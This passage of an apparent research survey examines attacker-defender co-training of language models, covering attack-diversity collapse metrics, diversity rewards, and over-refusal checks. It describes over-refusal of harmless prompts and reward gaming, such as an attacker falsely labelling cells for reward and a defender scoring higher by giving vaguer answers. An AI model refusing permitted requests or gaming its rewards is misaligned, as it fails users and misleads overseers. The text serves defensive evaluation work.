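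The self-play attacker still used a fairly narrow range of tactics, with five making up about 99% of its attacks. The gap between the two runs was smaller on harmless seeds alone, where the attacker-only run had 3.3 effective tactics and self-play had 4.9. The collapse was therefore worse on harmful seeds, and a combined figure would partly hide it.

The tactic labels cover only the last ten steps, but Liu and colleagues also tracked Self-BLEU and embedding similarity on held-out seeds during training. Averaged over three runs, diversity fell steadily in attacker-only training and stayed high in self-play, so the decline was visible before training ended. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, which shows that co-training alone doesn't prevent collapse.

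*Learning to Attack and Defend* tested two ways of preventing the loss of attack diversity. Both act on token entropy, which measures how spread out the attacker's next-token probabilities are and normally falls during training.

One remedy is to give the attacker a bonus for higher entropy when the average entropy of an attack's first five tokens is below 2.0 nats. It targets the first tokens because the opening words usually set the framing. The bonus is larger when the attacker's reward is low, to encourage it to explore. The other remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization, instead estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy and rescales the updates so that the two effects cancel out.

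The team trained three attackers for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1. They differed only in the remedy:

| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy-flow optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more diverse) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

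The entropy bonus increased diversity as measured by Self-BLEU, but lowered the success rate by about ten points. When the team read the attacks, they found that the changes were mostly superficial. The attacker now wrote about documentaries, screenplays, training courses and security consultants as well as thrillers, but each was still a harmless fictional or professional setting for the same harmful request. Entropy-flow optimization kept token entropy stable, but the attacker still used thrillers and crime novels. The method's correction stayed small throughout because the updates were already nearly balanced.

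A fall in token entropy is a useful warning because the training algorithm can compute entropy at every step, but these results show that a stable value doesn't mean the attacker has several strategies. The paper attributes the collapse to the reward, which favours whichever framing reliably works and gives the attacker no incentive to try others.

The paper also suggests that narrow attacks may have left the co-trained defender weak against unfamiliar jailbreaks. Its best defender gave harmful answers to 24.0% of the prompts in DAN, a collection of user-written jailbreaks, compared with 10.3% for the defender trained by Paulus and colleagues. This comparison is weak evidence about diversity, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

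### A threshold for collapse

*DACE* defines collapse over a grid of 12 risk categories, such as privacy and violent crime, and 10 attack styles, such as role play and slang. Each of the 120 cells combines one category with one style. If *B* is the set of cells, the entropy condition for collapse is

H / ln |*B*| < τ

The highest possible entropy is ln 120, or 4.787. The definition leaves the threshold τ open.

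*DACE* then compares its attacker with the one in *MAGIC*, Wen and colleagues' system, which does not reward diversity. The table gives the results for the last 15 training steps. The normalized entropy and the effective number are calculated from the published entropies.

| Measure | *MAGIC* attacker | *DACE* attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 45.83% (55 cells) | 88.33% (106 cells) |
| Entropy (nats) | 3.382 | 3.457 |
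| Entropy divided by ln 120 | 0.706 | 0.722 |
| Effective number of cells | 29.4 | 31.7 |
| Mean embedding similarity | 0.331 | 0.326 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.500 | 0.434 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.546 | 0.616 |

By coverage, the other attacker is nearly twice as varied as *MAGIC*'s (106 cells against 55), but their entropies are almost equal (0.722 and 0.706). Only a threshold between those two values would separate the attackers, and nobody could have chosen such a threshold in advance. The entropies are close because *MAGIC*'s attacks are spread fairly evenly over the cells they use, reaching 84% of the highest entropy possible with 55 cells. The other attacker reaches only 74% of the maximum for its 106 cells, so many of its extra cells must contain few attacks.

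*DACE* presents *MAGIC*'s low coverage as a sign that varied wording can hide a collapse in strategy. The two attackers are nearly equally diverse, however, by *DACE*'s own entropy-based definition. The difference in coverage may still matter, since the attacker with higher coverage did much better against models that neither had trained against.

The way the paper labelled *MAGIC*'s attacks adds some doubt. *MAGIC* doesn't name its strategies, so a classifier assigned its attacks to cells afterwards, and attacks that fitted no cell didn't count towards coverage. According to the paper, this if anything understates its own lead, but leaving attacks out can only lower *MAGIC*'s coverage. The grid also favours the attacker that was trained on it and rewarded for filling it.

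The grid also mixes strategy with subject, because an attack's risk category depends largely on its seed. If an attacker uses only role play and its seeds are spread evenly over the 12 categories, it fills 12 cells equally. Its entropy is then ln 12, or 2.485, which is 0.52 of the maximum, so it would pass a threshold of 0.5 despite using only one style. Developers can avoid this by computing the entropy of styles within each risk category, which would be 0 here. Even then, about half of the ten styles are mainly ways of wording a request, such as slang, misspellings and rare dialects, so an attacker can still raise its entropy by rewording its requests.

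Thresholds for normalized entropy don't carry over from one list of attack tactics to another. On the list of 35 tactics that Liu and colleagues used, normalized entropy was about 0.18 for the attacker-only run and 0.43 for self-play. A threshold of 0.5 would flag both runs, even though the team considers the self-play run healthy. It is safer to compare a run with its own early checkpoints, using the same list throughout.

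When the difference is large, however, entropy can give a clear and early warning. *DACE* includes a run without the diversity reward. At step 100 of 300, this narrower run had an entropy of 2.54 and coverage of 34.5%, compared with 4.05 and 89.2% for the full system. Its entropy then fell slightly to 2.49, while the full system's rose to 4.32. The warning was therefore available by a third of the way through training, and perhaps sooner, but the paper gives no earlier figures for the narrower run. The defender's success rates would not have revealed the problem without the full system for comparison. The narrower run's defender gave harmful answers to 15.0% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, which was better than *MAGIC*'s 19.8% but worse than the full system's 6.8%. Each of these runs used a single random seed.

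These entropies describe an archive of successful attacks, which can differ widely from the attacker's current output. In the full system, the final archive had an entropy of 4.298, or about 74 effective cells, while the attacks from the last 15 steps had 3.457, or about 32. An archive keeps old attacks, so it can look varied after the attacker's output has narrowed. Counting only successes can also make the attacker look less varied than it is. If the defender learns to resist nine of ten tactics, the successes will all use the tenth, even if the attacker still tries all ten. To detect attack collapse, developers should count all valid attacks from recent steps, including those that failed.

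### Rewarding diversity

Rewarding diversity is an obvious response to collapse, but it can also reward an attacker for raising the diversity score without varying its attacks more. *TriPlay-RL* penalizes its attacker for high Self-BLEU and sentence similarity. *DACE* argues that an attacker can avoid such a penalty by rewording the same strategy. It doesn't test this on *TriPlay-RL*, but in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Self-BLEU improved a good deal with an entropy bonus while the underlying trick stayed the same.

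*DACE* therefore rewards variety in strategy. For each attack, it calculates how much adding the attack to the archive would raise the archive's entropy. It then divides this by the largest rise that any cell could have given:

diversity reward = max(0, entropy gain of this attack / largest possible gain)

In the earlier example of 100 attacks, another attack with the dominant tactic would lower the entropy from 0.500 to 0.496, so it would earn nothing. An attack with one of the nine rare tactics would raise the entropy to 0.537, the largest possible gain, and earn the full reward of 1. The gain is divided by the largest possible gain because a single attack hardly changes the entropy of a large archive, so the undivided gain would shrink towards zero during training. An attack that fails to make the defender err earns half the diversity reward.

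The attacker labels each attack with the cell it belongs to. This avoids running another classifier during training, but the attacker could get more reward by naming a rare cell and then writing its usual attack. To check for this, the team had a separate classifier relabel 4,000 attacks at each of three steps. The classifier's labels were never used in the reward, so training did not reward the attacker for exploiting the classifier's errors.

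| Agreement between declared and checked labels | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk category | 96.25% | 97.88% | 97.13% |
| Attack style | 95.95% | 97.53% | 96.65% |
| Both | 94.20% | 96.40% | 95.28% |

Agreement did not fall during training, as it should have if the attacker had been learning to label its attacks falsely. The attacks with disputed labels were spread roughly evenly over the grid and earned no more diversity reward than the others. This is good evidence against widespread false labelling, although the audit covers only one model and one random seed.

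The remaining labeling errors affect coverage more than entropy. At step 300, about 189 of the 4,000 labels disagreed. If 189 wrong labels were spread at random over 120 cells, they would land in about 79% of them, so coverage would look high even for an attacker that used very few cells. Requiring several attacks before a cell counts as covered would make the figure more reliable.

Developers can also collect the attacker's labels without rewarding variety. When the team added the grid to *MAGIC*'s training but gave no reward for covering it, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against the defender hardly changed, from 19.8% to 19.3%. Asking for labels seems to have little effect on the outcome, and the attacker has no incentive to misreport labels that don't affect its reward. Early labels may be unreliable, however. An attacker not previously trained on worked examples often left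 out the label or named a cell that didn't exist.

### Comparing one step with another

All of these measures depend on sample size. As a sample grows, Self-BLEU tends to rise because each attack has more others to overlap with, and Distinct-2 tends to fall because new word pairs become rarer. Distinct-2 also falls when attacks get longer, so developers should cut attacks to the same length before comparing scores.

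Small samples also make strategies look less varied than they are. If an attacker used all 120 cells equally often, a sample of 64 attacks would cover only about 50 cells on average, or 41%. A sample of 1,000 attacks from the same attacker would cover practically every cell. *DACE* reports 45.83% coverage for *MAGIC* and treats it as a sign of collapse, although this is higher than the 41% expected from 64 perfectly varied attacks.

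Entropy has the same bias. A standard approximation for the shortfall is (K − 1)/(2N) nats, where K is the number of tactics in use and N is the number of attacks. For 120 cells and 250 attacks, the shortfall is about 0.24 nats, more than three times the difference between the two attackers compared above. For the list of 35 tactics, it is at most 0.07 nats, too little to affect the conclusion of Liu and colleagues.

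The choice of seeds also affects measured diversity. If one batch contains mostly fraud seeds and the next contains a wide mix, embedding diversity rises even though the attacker hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by giving both attackers the same seeds and using the same random seed for sampling.

Developers can apply the same principle within a run by setting aside a fixed set of seeds that the attacker never trains on. For example, they could choose 25 harmful and 25 harmless seeds and have each checkpoint write four attacks per seed, which gives 200 attacks per checkpoint. The attacker's instructions, sampling temperature (which controls how random its choices are) and length limit must stay the same across checkpoints. The embedding model, classifier and list of tactics must also stay the same, since a new version of any of them could shift the scores.

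Removing invalid attacks changes the sample size again. If one checkpoint has 190 valid attacks and another has 150, developers should draw 150 at random from the first before comparing the two sets. Having very few valid attacks is a more urgent problem for a checkpoint than low diversity.

With four attacks per seed, developers can measure embedding similarity separately for attacks on the same seed and attacks on different seeds. If only the similarity between seeds rises, the attacker is probably drifting towards one subject. If the similarity within seeds rises, it is finding fewer ways to rewrite each request. Neither measure may detect a single trick used on every seed, so developers still need the tactic labels.

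Developers can estimate how large a change must be to be meaningful by recomputing each score many times on random selections of the 50 seeds, drawn with replacement. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on which seeds they chose. A fall well outside that spread at two or three checkpoints in a row is a much better reason for an alarm than one low value.

Self-BLEU, Distinct-2 and embeddings are quick enough to compute on the training batches at every step, and pooling several steps evens out the differences between seeds. Labelling tactics with a large language model takes longer, so developers may prefer to do it only every 10 or 20 steps, on attacks generated from the fixed seeds. In a run of 200 steps, labelling 200 attacks every 20 steps would require 2,000 labels.

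## Refusals of harmless requests

A defender can resist even readable and varied attacks by refusing every request, which makes it useless. The most direct check for this is the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defender refuses. Most papers report compliance, the share it answers, so 95% compliance is a 5% refusal rate.

### Running the check

At scheduled checks, the current defender answers a fixed set of harmless prompts, and a classifier labels each answer as a refusal or not. The first check should come before training, because ordinary chat models already refuse some harmless prompts and only the increase matters.

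Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, ran such a check after every defender update, using 56 everyday instructions from the public collection Alpaca. In two co-training runs with 12 updates each, the defender never refused more than one prompt beyond those the original model refused. One prompt is 1.8% of the set, which is the smallest change the check can detect. If a defender had begun to refuse 5% of the requests it used to answer, a random sample of 56 would show at most one new refusal 22% of the time. If it had begun to refuse 10%, the chance would be 2%. The result is therefore evidence against a large rise in refusals but doesn't rule out a small one.

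Training in these runs was also unlikely to make the defender start refusing harmless requests. Each update took only about 12 optimizer steps and included harmless examples meant to preserve normal answers. In the last four iterations of the main run, 57% to 65% of the training attacks still succeeded. A flat refusal rate is stronger evidence against over-refusal when the defender has also become much safer.

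Developers can recognize the defender's refusals with the same phrase searches or classifiers they use on the attacker. *RedTWIZ* (2025), an attack system built for red-teaming tournaments, searched for wording such as "Sorry, I cannot help you". A phrase search misses refusals that are worded differently, and it can flag an answer that apologizes and then helps. Classifiers based on language models avoid many of these errors. Liu and colleagues use WildGuard, while *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini and counts full and partial refusals separately. Counting partial refusals separately is useful during training because a defender may start to withhold parts of its answers before it declines whole requests.

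The settings for generating answers should stay the same from check to check, as they should for the attacker's samples. Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes random variation, and give the classifier at most 512 tokens of the answer, without the private reasoning.

If checks are 50 steps apart, a defender that starts refusing harmless requests over the course of 30 steps can make that whole change between two checks. Refusals can also be tracked on the training batches between checks with almost no extra computation, since Self-RedTeam's judge already labels every answer as a refusal or not. With that system's mix of prompts, a batch of 128 would contain about 32 plain harmless seeds and 32 rewritten ones, so ten steps would supply about 320 of each. Because these prompts change at every step, small changes in the defender are harder to see than on a fixed set.

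### Three sets of harmless prompts

The defender's refusal rate on harmless prompts depends heavily on which prompts developers use. Ordinary requests, such as those in the Alpaca dataset, show whether the defender still works for most users.

Other prompts are harmless but sound dangerous. XSTest contains 250 of them, written by hand, including questions like how to kill a Linux process. OR-Bench is also built around such prompts, but the OR-Bench results from Liu and colleagues and in *DACE* come from a companion set of toxic prompts. The defender should refuse these, so a high refusal rate there is a good result.

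The remaining set contains harmless seeds that the current attacker has rewritten to look like attacks. WildJailbreak's harmless adversarial prompts are equivalent, but they are fixed and come from outside the run. Paulus and colleagues associate XSTest with lexical over-refusal and WildJailbreak with structural over-refusal. XSTest prompts can trigger a refusal through single words such as "kill", whereas WildJailbreak's can trigger one because the whole prompt is written in a form that resembles a jailbreak.

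Refusals of the current attacker's rewrites are hard to interpret because both models are changing. A rise in the refusal rate can mean that the defender has become more cautious, that the attacker has become better at provoking refusals, or that the attacker has stopped preserving the intent of its seeds. If 20% of the rewritten harmless seeds have become harmful and the defender refuses exactly those, the measured rate is 20% even though the defender has made no mistake. Developers should exclude unfaithful rewrites from the measurement. They can also save a batch of rewrites from an early checkpoint and give it to every later defender, so that any change in the refusal rate comes from the defender alone.

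A low refusal rate on the current rewrites can also be misleading, because the defender trains on those same prompts. In Paulus and colleagues' experiments, the defender trained against a Llama attacker refused many of WildJailbreak's harmless disguised prompts. They suspect that the attacker was too weak to write many of the harmless prompts that are hardest to recognize as harmless, so the defender had little practice with them. Developers therefore also need to test the defender on harmless disguised prompts from outside the run.

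### Which set should move first

Refusals should spread from the prompts that most resemble attacks to those that resemble them least. Compliance should fall first on disguised harmless prompts, because they have the same form as the disguised harmful prompts that the defender is rewarded for refusing. It should fall later on XSTest prompts, which are closer to the plain harmless seeds that the defender is rewarded for answering. Ordinary requests look least like attacks and should be affected last, but they can still be refused, as the arithmetic problem about an ice cream truck was.

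The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the defenders answered before and after training. All the Llama defenders started from Llama-3.1-8B, and the Qwen defenders started from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Defender | WildJailbreak, disguised harmless prompts | XSTest, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Llama, self-play without private reasoning | 98.4% → 52.8% | 92.4% → 98.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama, latent adversarial training | 98.4% → 82.4% | 92.4% → 0.4% |
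| Paulus and colleagues, Llama, main method | 98.8% → 69.9% | 84.4% → 88.0% |
| Paulus and colleagues, Llama, GRPO | 98.8% → 45.6% | 84.4% → 80.8% |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Qwen, 7B attacker | 99.2% → 95.6% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Qwen, 14B attacker | 99.2% → 88.8% | 95.6% → 93.6% |
| *DACE*, Llama | 99.2% → 96.0% | 90.8% → 89.4% |

Most of these results fit the expected order. Over-refusal by Paulus and colleagues' main Llama defender fell from 15.6% to 12.0% on XSTest but rose from 1.2% to 30.1% on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts, so testing only on XSTest would have missed the increase. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, replacing the 7B attacker with a stronger 14B one lowered compliance by 6.8 points on the disguised prompts but by only 2 points on XSTest.

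The pattern is also consistent across the five models that Liu and colleagues trained by self-play without private reasoning. Compliance on disguised prompts fell in all five, by between 4 and 52 points. On XSTest, compliance rose in three models, and the largest fall was 6.4 points.

LifelongSA, which also trains an attacker and a defender, in alternating phases, is a more extreme case. Paulus and colleagues tested its publicly released defender, which is based on the older Llama-3-8B. It answered 59.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts and only 11.2% of the disguised ones. It was also the safest of the four defences they compared on most of the attack tests, with an ASR of 0.1% on WildJailbreak.

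There is less evidence about ordinary requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* found that over-refusal was consistently worse on XSTest than on prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of everyday conversations. But it tested filters and other protections added to finished models, so its results show which prompts are more sensitive, not what happens during training. *RedTWIZ* also provides only indirect evidence. Four of the five defenders it faced often refused harmless role-play openings, but most of the defenders readily answered opening questions that resembled their normal tasks.

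Latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations instead of having an attacker write prompts, reverses the order. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the Llama defender trained this way answered one in 250 of the harmless XSTest prompts but 82.4% of the disguised harmless prompts. It gave harmful answers to 2.3% of HarmBench's adversarial prompts, none of HarmBench's plain prompts, and 1.0% of DAN prompts, but to 13.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts. The defender may have learned to react to alarming subjects rather than to the form of a jailbreak, which would explain both results on disguised prompts.

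That collapse isn't typical of the method. When Paulus and colleagues tested a public checkpoint trained with it, based on Llama-3-8B, the model answered 62.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts and 68.0% of the disguised prompts. Liu and colleagues themselves describe the method as sensitive to technical choices, such as which layers of the network it targets. The collapse is still a good reason to track both sets, because a developer who tracked only the disguised prompts would have missed that the model refused almost all of XSTest.

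None of these papers plots all three sets over the course of a run, so the expected order is inferred from finished models. Tava's repeated checks cover only ordinary requests. Paulus and colleagues come closest. They say their learning curves show the difference between lexical and structural over-refusal as a gap between compliance in training and compliance in validation, which used 256 disguised harmless prompts. But their published curves show judge rewards for Qwen, not refusal rates for Llama, where the problem was worst. It is therefore unknown how many steps of warning the disguised prompts give before refusal rates change on the other sets.

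### How large a change has to be

A refusal rate measured on a limited number of prompts is only an estimate. If the defender refuses a share *p* of *n* prompts, and the prompts are a random sample of the requests the developer cares about, then:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 250 prompts and a refusal rate of 5%, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 250), or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.7 points, either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2.3% to 7.7%.

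Suppose a later checkpoint refuses 7% of a different sample of 250 prompts. The standard error of the difference, which includes the sampling error of both measurements, is 2.1 points. The 95% interval for the change is from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 6.2, so the apparent rise could easily be noise. To detect a change from 5% to 7% at least 80% of the time, a developer would need about 2,200 new prompts at each check.

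Several published differences are no larger than this. *DACE*'s Llama defender answered 89.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 90.8% for the original model. This difference is half a standard error, so it is not evidence of over-refusal. The same paper reports that a 14-billion-parameter defender from *MAGIC* answered 88.8%, compared with 93.6% before training. That drop of 4.8 points has a margin of error of 4.9 points, so it narrowly misses statistical significance.

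Differences between training runs are a separate source of uncertainty. *Learning to Attack and Defend* repeated its full method with three random seeds and found a standard deviation of 1.8 points on XSTest. Liu and colleagues report a mean compliance of 80.6% on disguised prompts across eight checkpoints, with a spread of 7.1 points. This variation matters when comparing training methods, but much less when a developer wants to know whether the defender in the current run has started to refuse more.

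### Comparing answers to the same prompts

Developers can detect smaller changes in the refusal rate by giving every checkpoint the same prompts and counting the answers that switched between refusal and compliance. Some prompts draw a refusal from almost any model and others from almost none, so if each checkpoint gets a separate sample, one sample may happen to contain more prompts that models tend to refuse. Reusing the prompts removes this difference, and only the switched answers provide information about the change.

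Suppose the original model refuses 12 of 250 prompts and a later checkpoint refuses 18, a rise from 4.8% to 7.2%. The totals are compatible with very different changes:

| | Refused before, answered now | Answered before, refused now | Change and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only added | 0 | 6 | +2.4 points (0.5 to 4.3) |
| Refusals added and removed | 6 | 12 | +2.4 points (−0.9 to 5.7) |
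| Separate samples | unknown | unknown | +2.4 points (−1.8 to 6.6) |

McNemar's test compares how many prompts switch from answered to refused with how many switch the other way. If both directions were equally likely, six switches would all go the same way only 3% of the time, and 18 switches would split 12 to 6 or more unevenly 24% of the time. In the best case, where the defender only adds refusals, about 400 fixed prompts are enough to detect a rise in refusals from 5% to 7% four times out of five. Using new prompts at each check would require 2,200 every time.

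The same comparison could settle the *MAGIC* case. XSTest is a fixed set, so the fall of 4.8 points corresponds to a net increase of 12 refusals. If the defender began refusing 12 prompts and stopped refusing none, the change would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If it began refusing 28 and stopped refusing 16, the evidence would remain weak. The saved answers are needed to distinguish these possibilities because the published percentages show only the net change.

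Frequent checks cause false alarms here too. Repeating the test at the next checkpoint is weaker confirmation than it seems, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and tend to refuse the same prompts. A better check is a reserve set of harmless prompts, used only after an alarm on the regular set. If refusals have also risen on the reserve set, the change isn't limited to a few prompts in the regular set.

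Reading the newly refused prompts takes little time and can reveal what the defender is reacting to. If six new refusals all involve medicines, that suggests a problem with one subject, and adding more harmless seeds about medicines might fix it. If the six prompts share only a role-play opening, the defender is probably reacting to their form.

### Redirections that count as refusals or as help

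Judges can disagree about whether an answer is a refusal. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the defender gives only general safety tips and advice to read the labels. A strict judge may call this a refusal because it doesn't answer the question, while a lenient one may accept it as safe help.

Such disagreements probably explain much of the variation in published scores for the same model. Paulus and colleagues report that the original Qwen2.5-7B answers 82.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while *DACE* reports 94.0%, Liu and colleagues 94.8% and *Learning to Attack and Defend* 95.6%. Safety training can't explain the differences, because all four figures are for the original model. Only Paulus and colleagues replaced the test suite's usual judge with GPT-4o, so the judge is the most likely cause of their lower figure.

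*Learning to Attack and Defend* mixes two of these scales in one table. It reports XSTest compliance of 95.6% and 93.6% for its own defenders and copies the figures for two rivals from Paulus and colleagues, 82.8% for Self-RedTeam and 81.2% for the Paulus defender. The paper concludes that its defenders comply more often, but their apparent lead of more than 10 points comes from the difference in measurement. Relative to each team's own measurement of the original model, compliance changed by 0 and −2.0 points for the paper's defenders, +0.4 for Self-RedTeam and −1.2 for the Paulus defender.

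Whether a score rises or falls during training can depend on how it is measured. The Self-RedTeam paper reports a 1.2-point gain on XSTest for its 7B Qwen defender, while *DACE* reports a 3.6-point loss. A developer who changes the refusal classifier during a run should therefore rescore the saved answers from earlier checkpoints, including those from before training.

### Test prompts that leak into training

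A set of harmless prompts is no longer a fair test if the defender has trained on it, because the defender may answer those prompts correctly and still refuse similar ones. Exact copies of test prompts in the training data are easy to find, but training on related prompts can also skew the test, though less severely. Liu and colleagues take both their training seeds and their disguised test prompts from WildJailbreak, although from different parts of it. The defender may therefore have trained on the same subjects as the test, even if not on the same wording.

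This overlap would make over-refusal look smaller than it is, so it can't account for low scores such as the 52.8% for Llama without private reasoning. High scores on a test with this overlap deserve more doubt. Liu and colleagues note a related problem with XSTest, whose prompts may have become easier for current models.

Developers can also make a test less reliable without training on it. If they choose the learning rate, the mix of seeds and the final checkpoint by the refusal rate on one set, they will tend to pick settings that happen to suit that set. The reserve prompts protect against this too, as long as nobody uses them to make these choices. An embedding model can help keep the reserve prompts separate from the training data by finding seeds that are close in meaning.

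### Evasive answers

A defender can avoid answering without explicitly refusing. Paulus and colleagues train for this on harmful prompts, using a judge that rewards deflection and scores a flat refusal only 3 to 5 out of 10. The defender therefore learns to withhold information without using the phrases that a search for refusals would detect.

The instructions for that judge include an example about baking a chocolate cake. A full recipe gets 0 for deflection, while an answer that names the usual ingredients, says that bakers combine and heat them, and mentions a likely oven temperature gets 6. The designers want such vague answers to harmful requests, but if the defender also gave them to harmless requests, a user who wanted to bake a cake would not get a usable recipe.

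Many refusal classifiers would count that paragraph as compliance, since it declines nothing and stays on topic. The benign refusal rate could then remain at 5% on all three sets while the answers became steadily less useful. Counting partial refusals catches only the cases where the defender makes clear that it is holding something back. To detect the rest, developers have to score how well each answer meets the request.

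## Helpfulness reward and what the reward curves show

The helpfulness reward scores how well the defender answers harmless requests, so it can fall even when the defender refuses nothing. AdvGRPO, the training system in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, uses a simple version. A judge model, GPT-4.1, grades each answer from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the request (*a*) and how detailed it is (*d*):

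helpfulness reward = *a* × *d* / 100

A full cake recipe that scores 9 for both fit and detail receives a reward of 0.81. A vague answer that only names the usual ingredients might score 9 for fit but 3 for detail, for a reward of 0.27.

### Splitting the reward

Developers can miss a fall in helpfulness if they plot only one total reward. Suppose half the prompts are harmful, and the defender's average safety reward rises from 0.60 to 0.95 while its helpfulness reward falls from 0.90 to 0.55. The overall average is 0.75 before and after.

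Adding the attacker's and defender's rewards together hides even more. In Self-RedTeam, the two roles' harm and refusal terms cancel out on rewritten prompts, so any change in the total on those prompts comes from the format and faithfulness terms. A rising curve may only mean that the model has learned to keep its reasoning separate from its answer.

Developers therefore need a curve for each role and each reward term, with harmful and harmless prompts plotted separately. Self-RedTeam's refusal term, for example, penalizes the defender equally for refusing a harmless prompt and for failing to refuse a harmful one, so the combined curve can stay flat if the defender refuses more harmless prompts but also more harmful ones.

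The AdvGRPO team plots the attacker's combined reward, the defender's safety on harmful prompts and the defender's helpfulness on harmless ones. In a run with a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a 7-billion-parameter defender, the attacker had already trained alone and its reward started high. The defender's safety then rose and the attacker's reward fell. Both fluctuated but settled after about 500 steps, and helpfulness stayed high throughout.

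AdvGRPO's helpfulness curve covers only plain harmless requests, because the attacker doesn't rewrite them. The curve therefore didn't show that the resulting defender had begun to refuse more of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts. A second helpfulness curve, for harmless prompts written to look like attacks, would track these refusals.

The safety curve can also mislead. AdvGRPO calculates the defender's safety reward from the same grades for fit and detail, plus a grade for harmful content (*c*):

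safety reward = 1 − *a* × (*c* + *d*) / 200

A refusal that gets 0 for fit earns the full reward of 1, while a safe answer that gets 6 for fit, 0 for harm and 8 for detail earns 0.76. The defender can therefore raise its safety reward by making safe answers vaguer. Logging the harm grade separately would show whether its answers have become less harmful.

### Normalizing each term separately

AdvGRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares their rewards within that group. The attacker earns one reward for the defender's answer and another for the quality of its own prompt, and a reasoning model earns a third for its reasoning. If the system added these rewards before normalizing them, the one that varied most would dominate.

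*GDPO* (2026), which introduced the alternative that AdvGRPO uses, points out that normalizing the sum of the rewards also discards information. In a group of two outputs with two yes-or-no rewards, the totals are 0 and 1 if one output earns a single reward and the other earns none. If the better output earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 and +1 in both cases, so the larger success counts no more than the smaller one. Normalizing each reward before summing gives −1 and +1 in the first case but −2 and +2 in the second. AdvGRPO then normalizes the results across the whole batch, which sets the overall scale but keeps the difference between the two cases.

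The evidence that this improves the defender is only weak. When the AdvGRPO team used a plain weighted sum instead, the ASR on WildJailbreak, averaged over three runs, rose from 21.8% to 30.4%. The standard deviations were 5.4 and 14.9 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

The team also removed two other components in turn. Helpfulness on held-out harmless prompts stayed high in every run, but the average WildJailbreak ASR ranged from 21.8% to 32.1% across the versions. A high helpfulness curve therefore shows little about how safe the defender is.

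Normalized rewards are no use for monitoring, because their average is zero at every step by construction. Developers should log the raw rewards.

### Worse answers without more refusals

Self-RedTeam shows how much answers can deteriorate while refusals stay rare. The table gives win rates against the reference model on AlpacaEval 2. In the defender-only runs, Liu and colleagues trained the model on a fixed set of prompts with no attacker.

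| Model | Original | Defender-only | Self-play | Self-play without private reasoning | Self-play with added fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.10 | 13.30 | 14.31 | 19.12 | 21.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.43 | 22.86 | 20.73 | 31.70 | 34.93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.91 | 22.51 | 20.99 | 37.73 | 38.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.74 | 21.88 | 17.68 | 23.33 | 21.41 |

After plain self-play, the 14B model's win rate had fallen by 16 points, but it refused slightly fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts. Its compliance on disguised harmless prompts fell from 99.2% to 95.5%. In the version without private reasoning, compliance fell slightly further, to 94.8%, even though the win rate held up.

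The drop also appears on IFEval, which doesn't depend on a judge's taste because a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as word limits. The share of prompts with every instruction followed fell from 80.4% to 69.1%. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed at 78.9%, so the model had become worse at doing what users asked without losing knowledge.

The attacker can't be the main cause, because the defender-only run's score also fell, to 22.51. Private reasoning is a more likely cause, since self-play without it scored 37.73. The defender-only runs probably used private reasoning too, because the paper describes only one version as lacking it.

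Private reasoning could lower the score in at least two ways. Self-RedTeam's reward ignores answer quality, so the model may work out a good answer in private and then give the user a thin one. Training in the reasoning format may also have damaged answers in the ordinary chat format, which Liu and colleagues used for their general capability tests. They don't test these explanations separately. Developers could do so by having one checkpoint answer the same harmless prompts in both formats. If the answers are poor only in the ordinary format, the format mismatch is the more likely cause.

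The added fine-tuning fits either explanation. Liu and colleagues took 30,000 harmless prompts, had the original model answer them, and then had it write reasoning that could have led to each answer. Training on these examples taught the model to reason first and then answer as well as the original model did. The win rate recovered fully, but the IFEval score rose only to 74.3%, recovering about half of its loss.

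Paulus and colleagues also found that refusal rates and response quality don't always change together. When they trained a Llama defender with GRPO, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 29.9 to 18.3, although it refused only slightly more of XSTest's harmless prompts. Their main method raised the Llama defender's score to 32.8 but made it refuse far more disguised harmless prompts. Developers need to measure both, because a model can be helpful on ordinary requests and still refuse unusual harmless ones.

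These benchmark scores come from finished models, so they don't show when the answers began to get worse, and Self-RedTeam's reward curves could not have shown this either. To track answer quality during training, a developer using the same reward could have a judge grade answers to 100 fixed harmless prompts every 20 steps, and log the grades without including them in the reward.

### Longer answers can score higher

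Judge models tend to prefer longer answers, so a defender can raise its helpfulness score by padding its answers. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for this by estimating the win rate with the effect of length removed. AdvGRPO's helpfulness formula has no such correction and explicitly rewards detail, but AdvGRPO limits each answer to 500 tokens, which restricts how much the defender can gain from padding.

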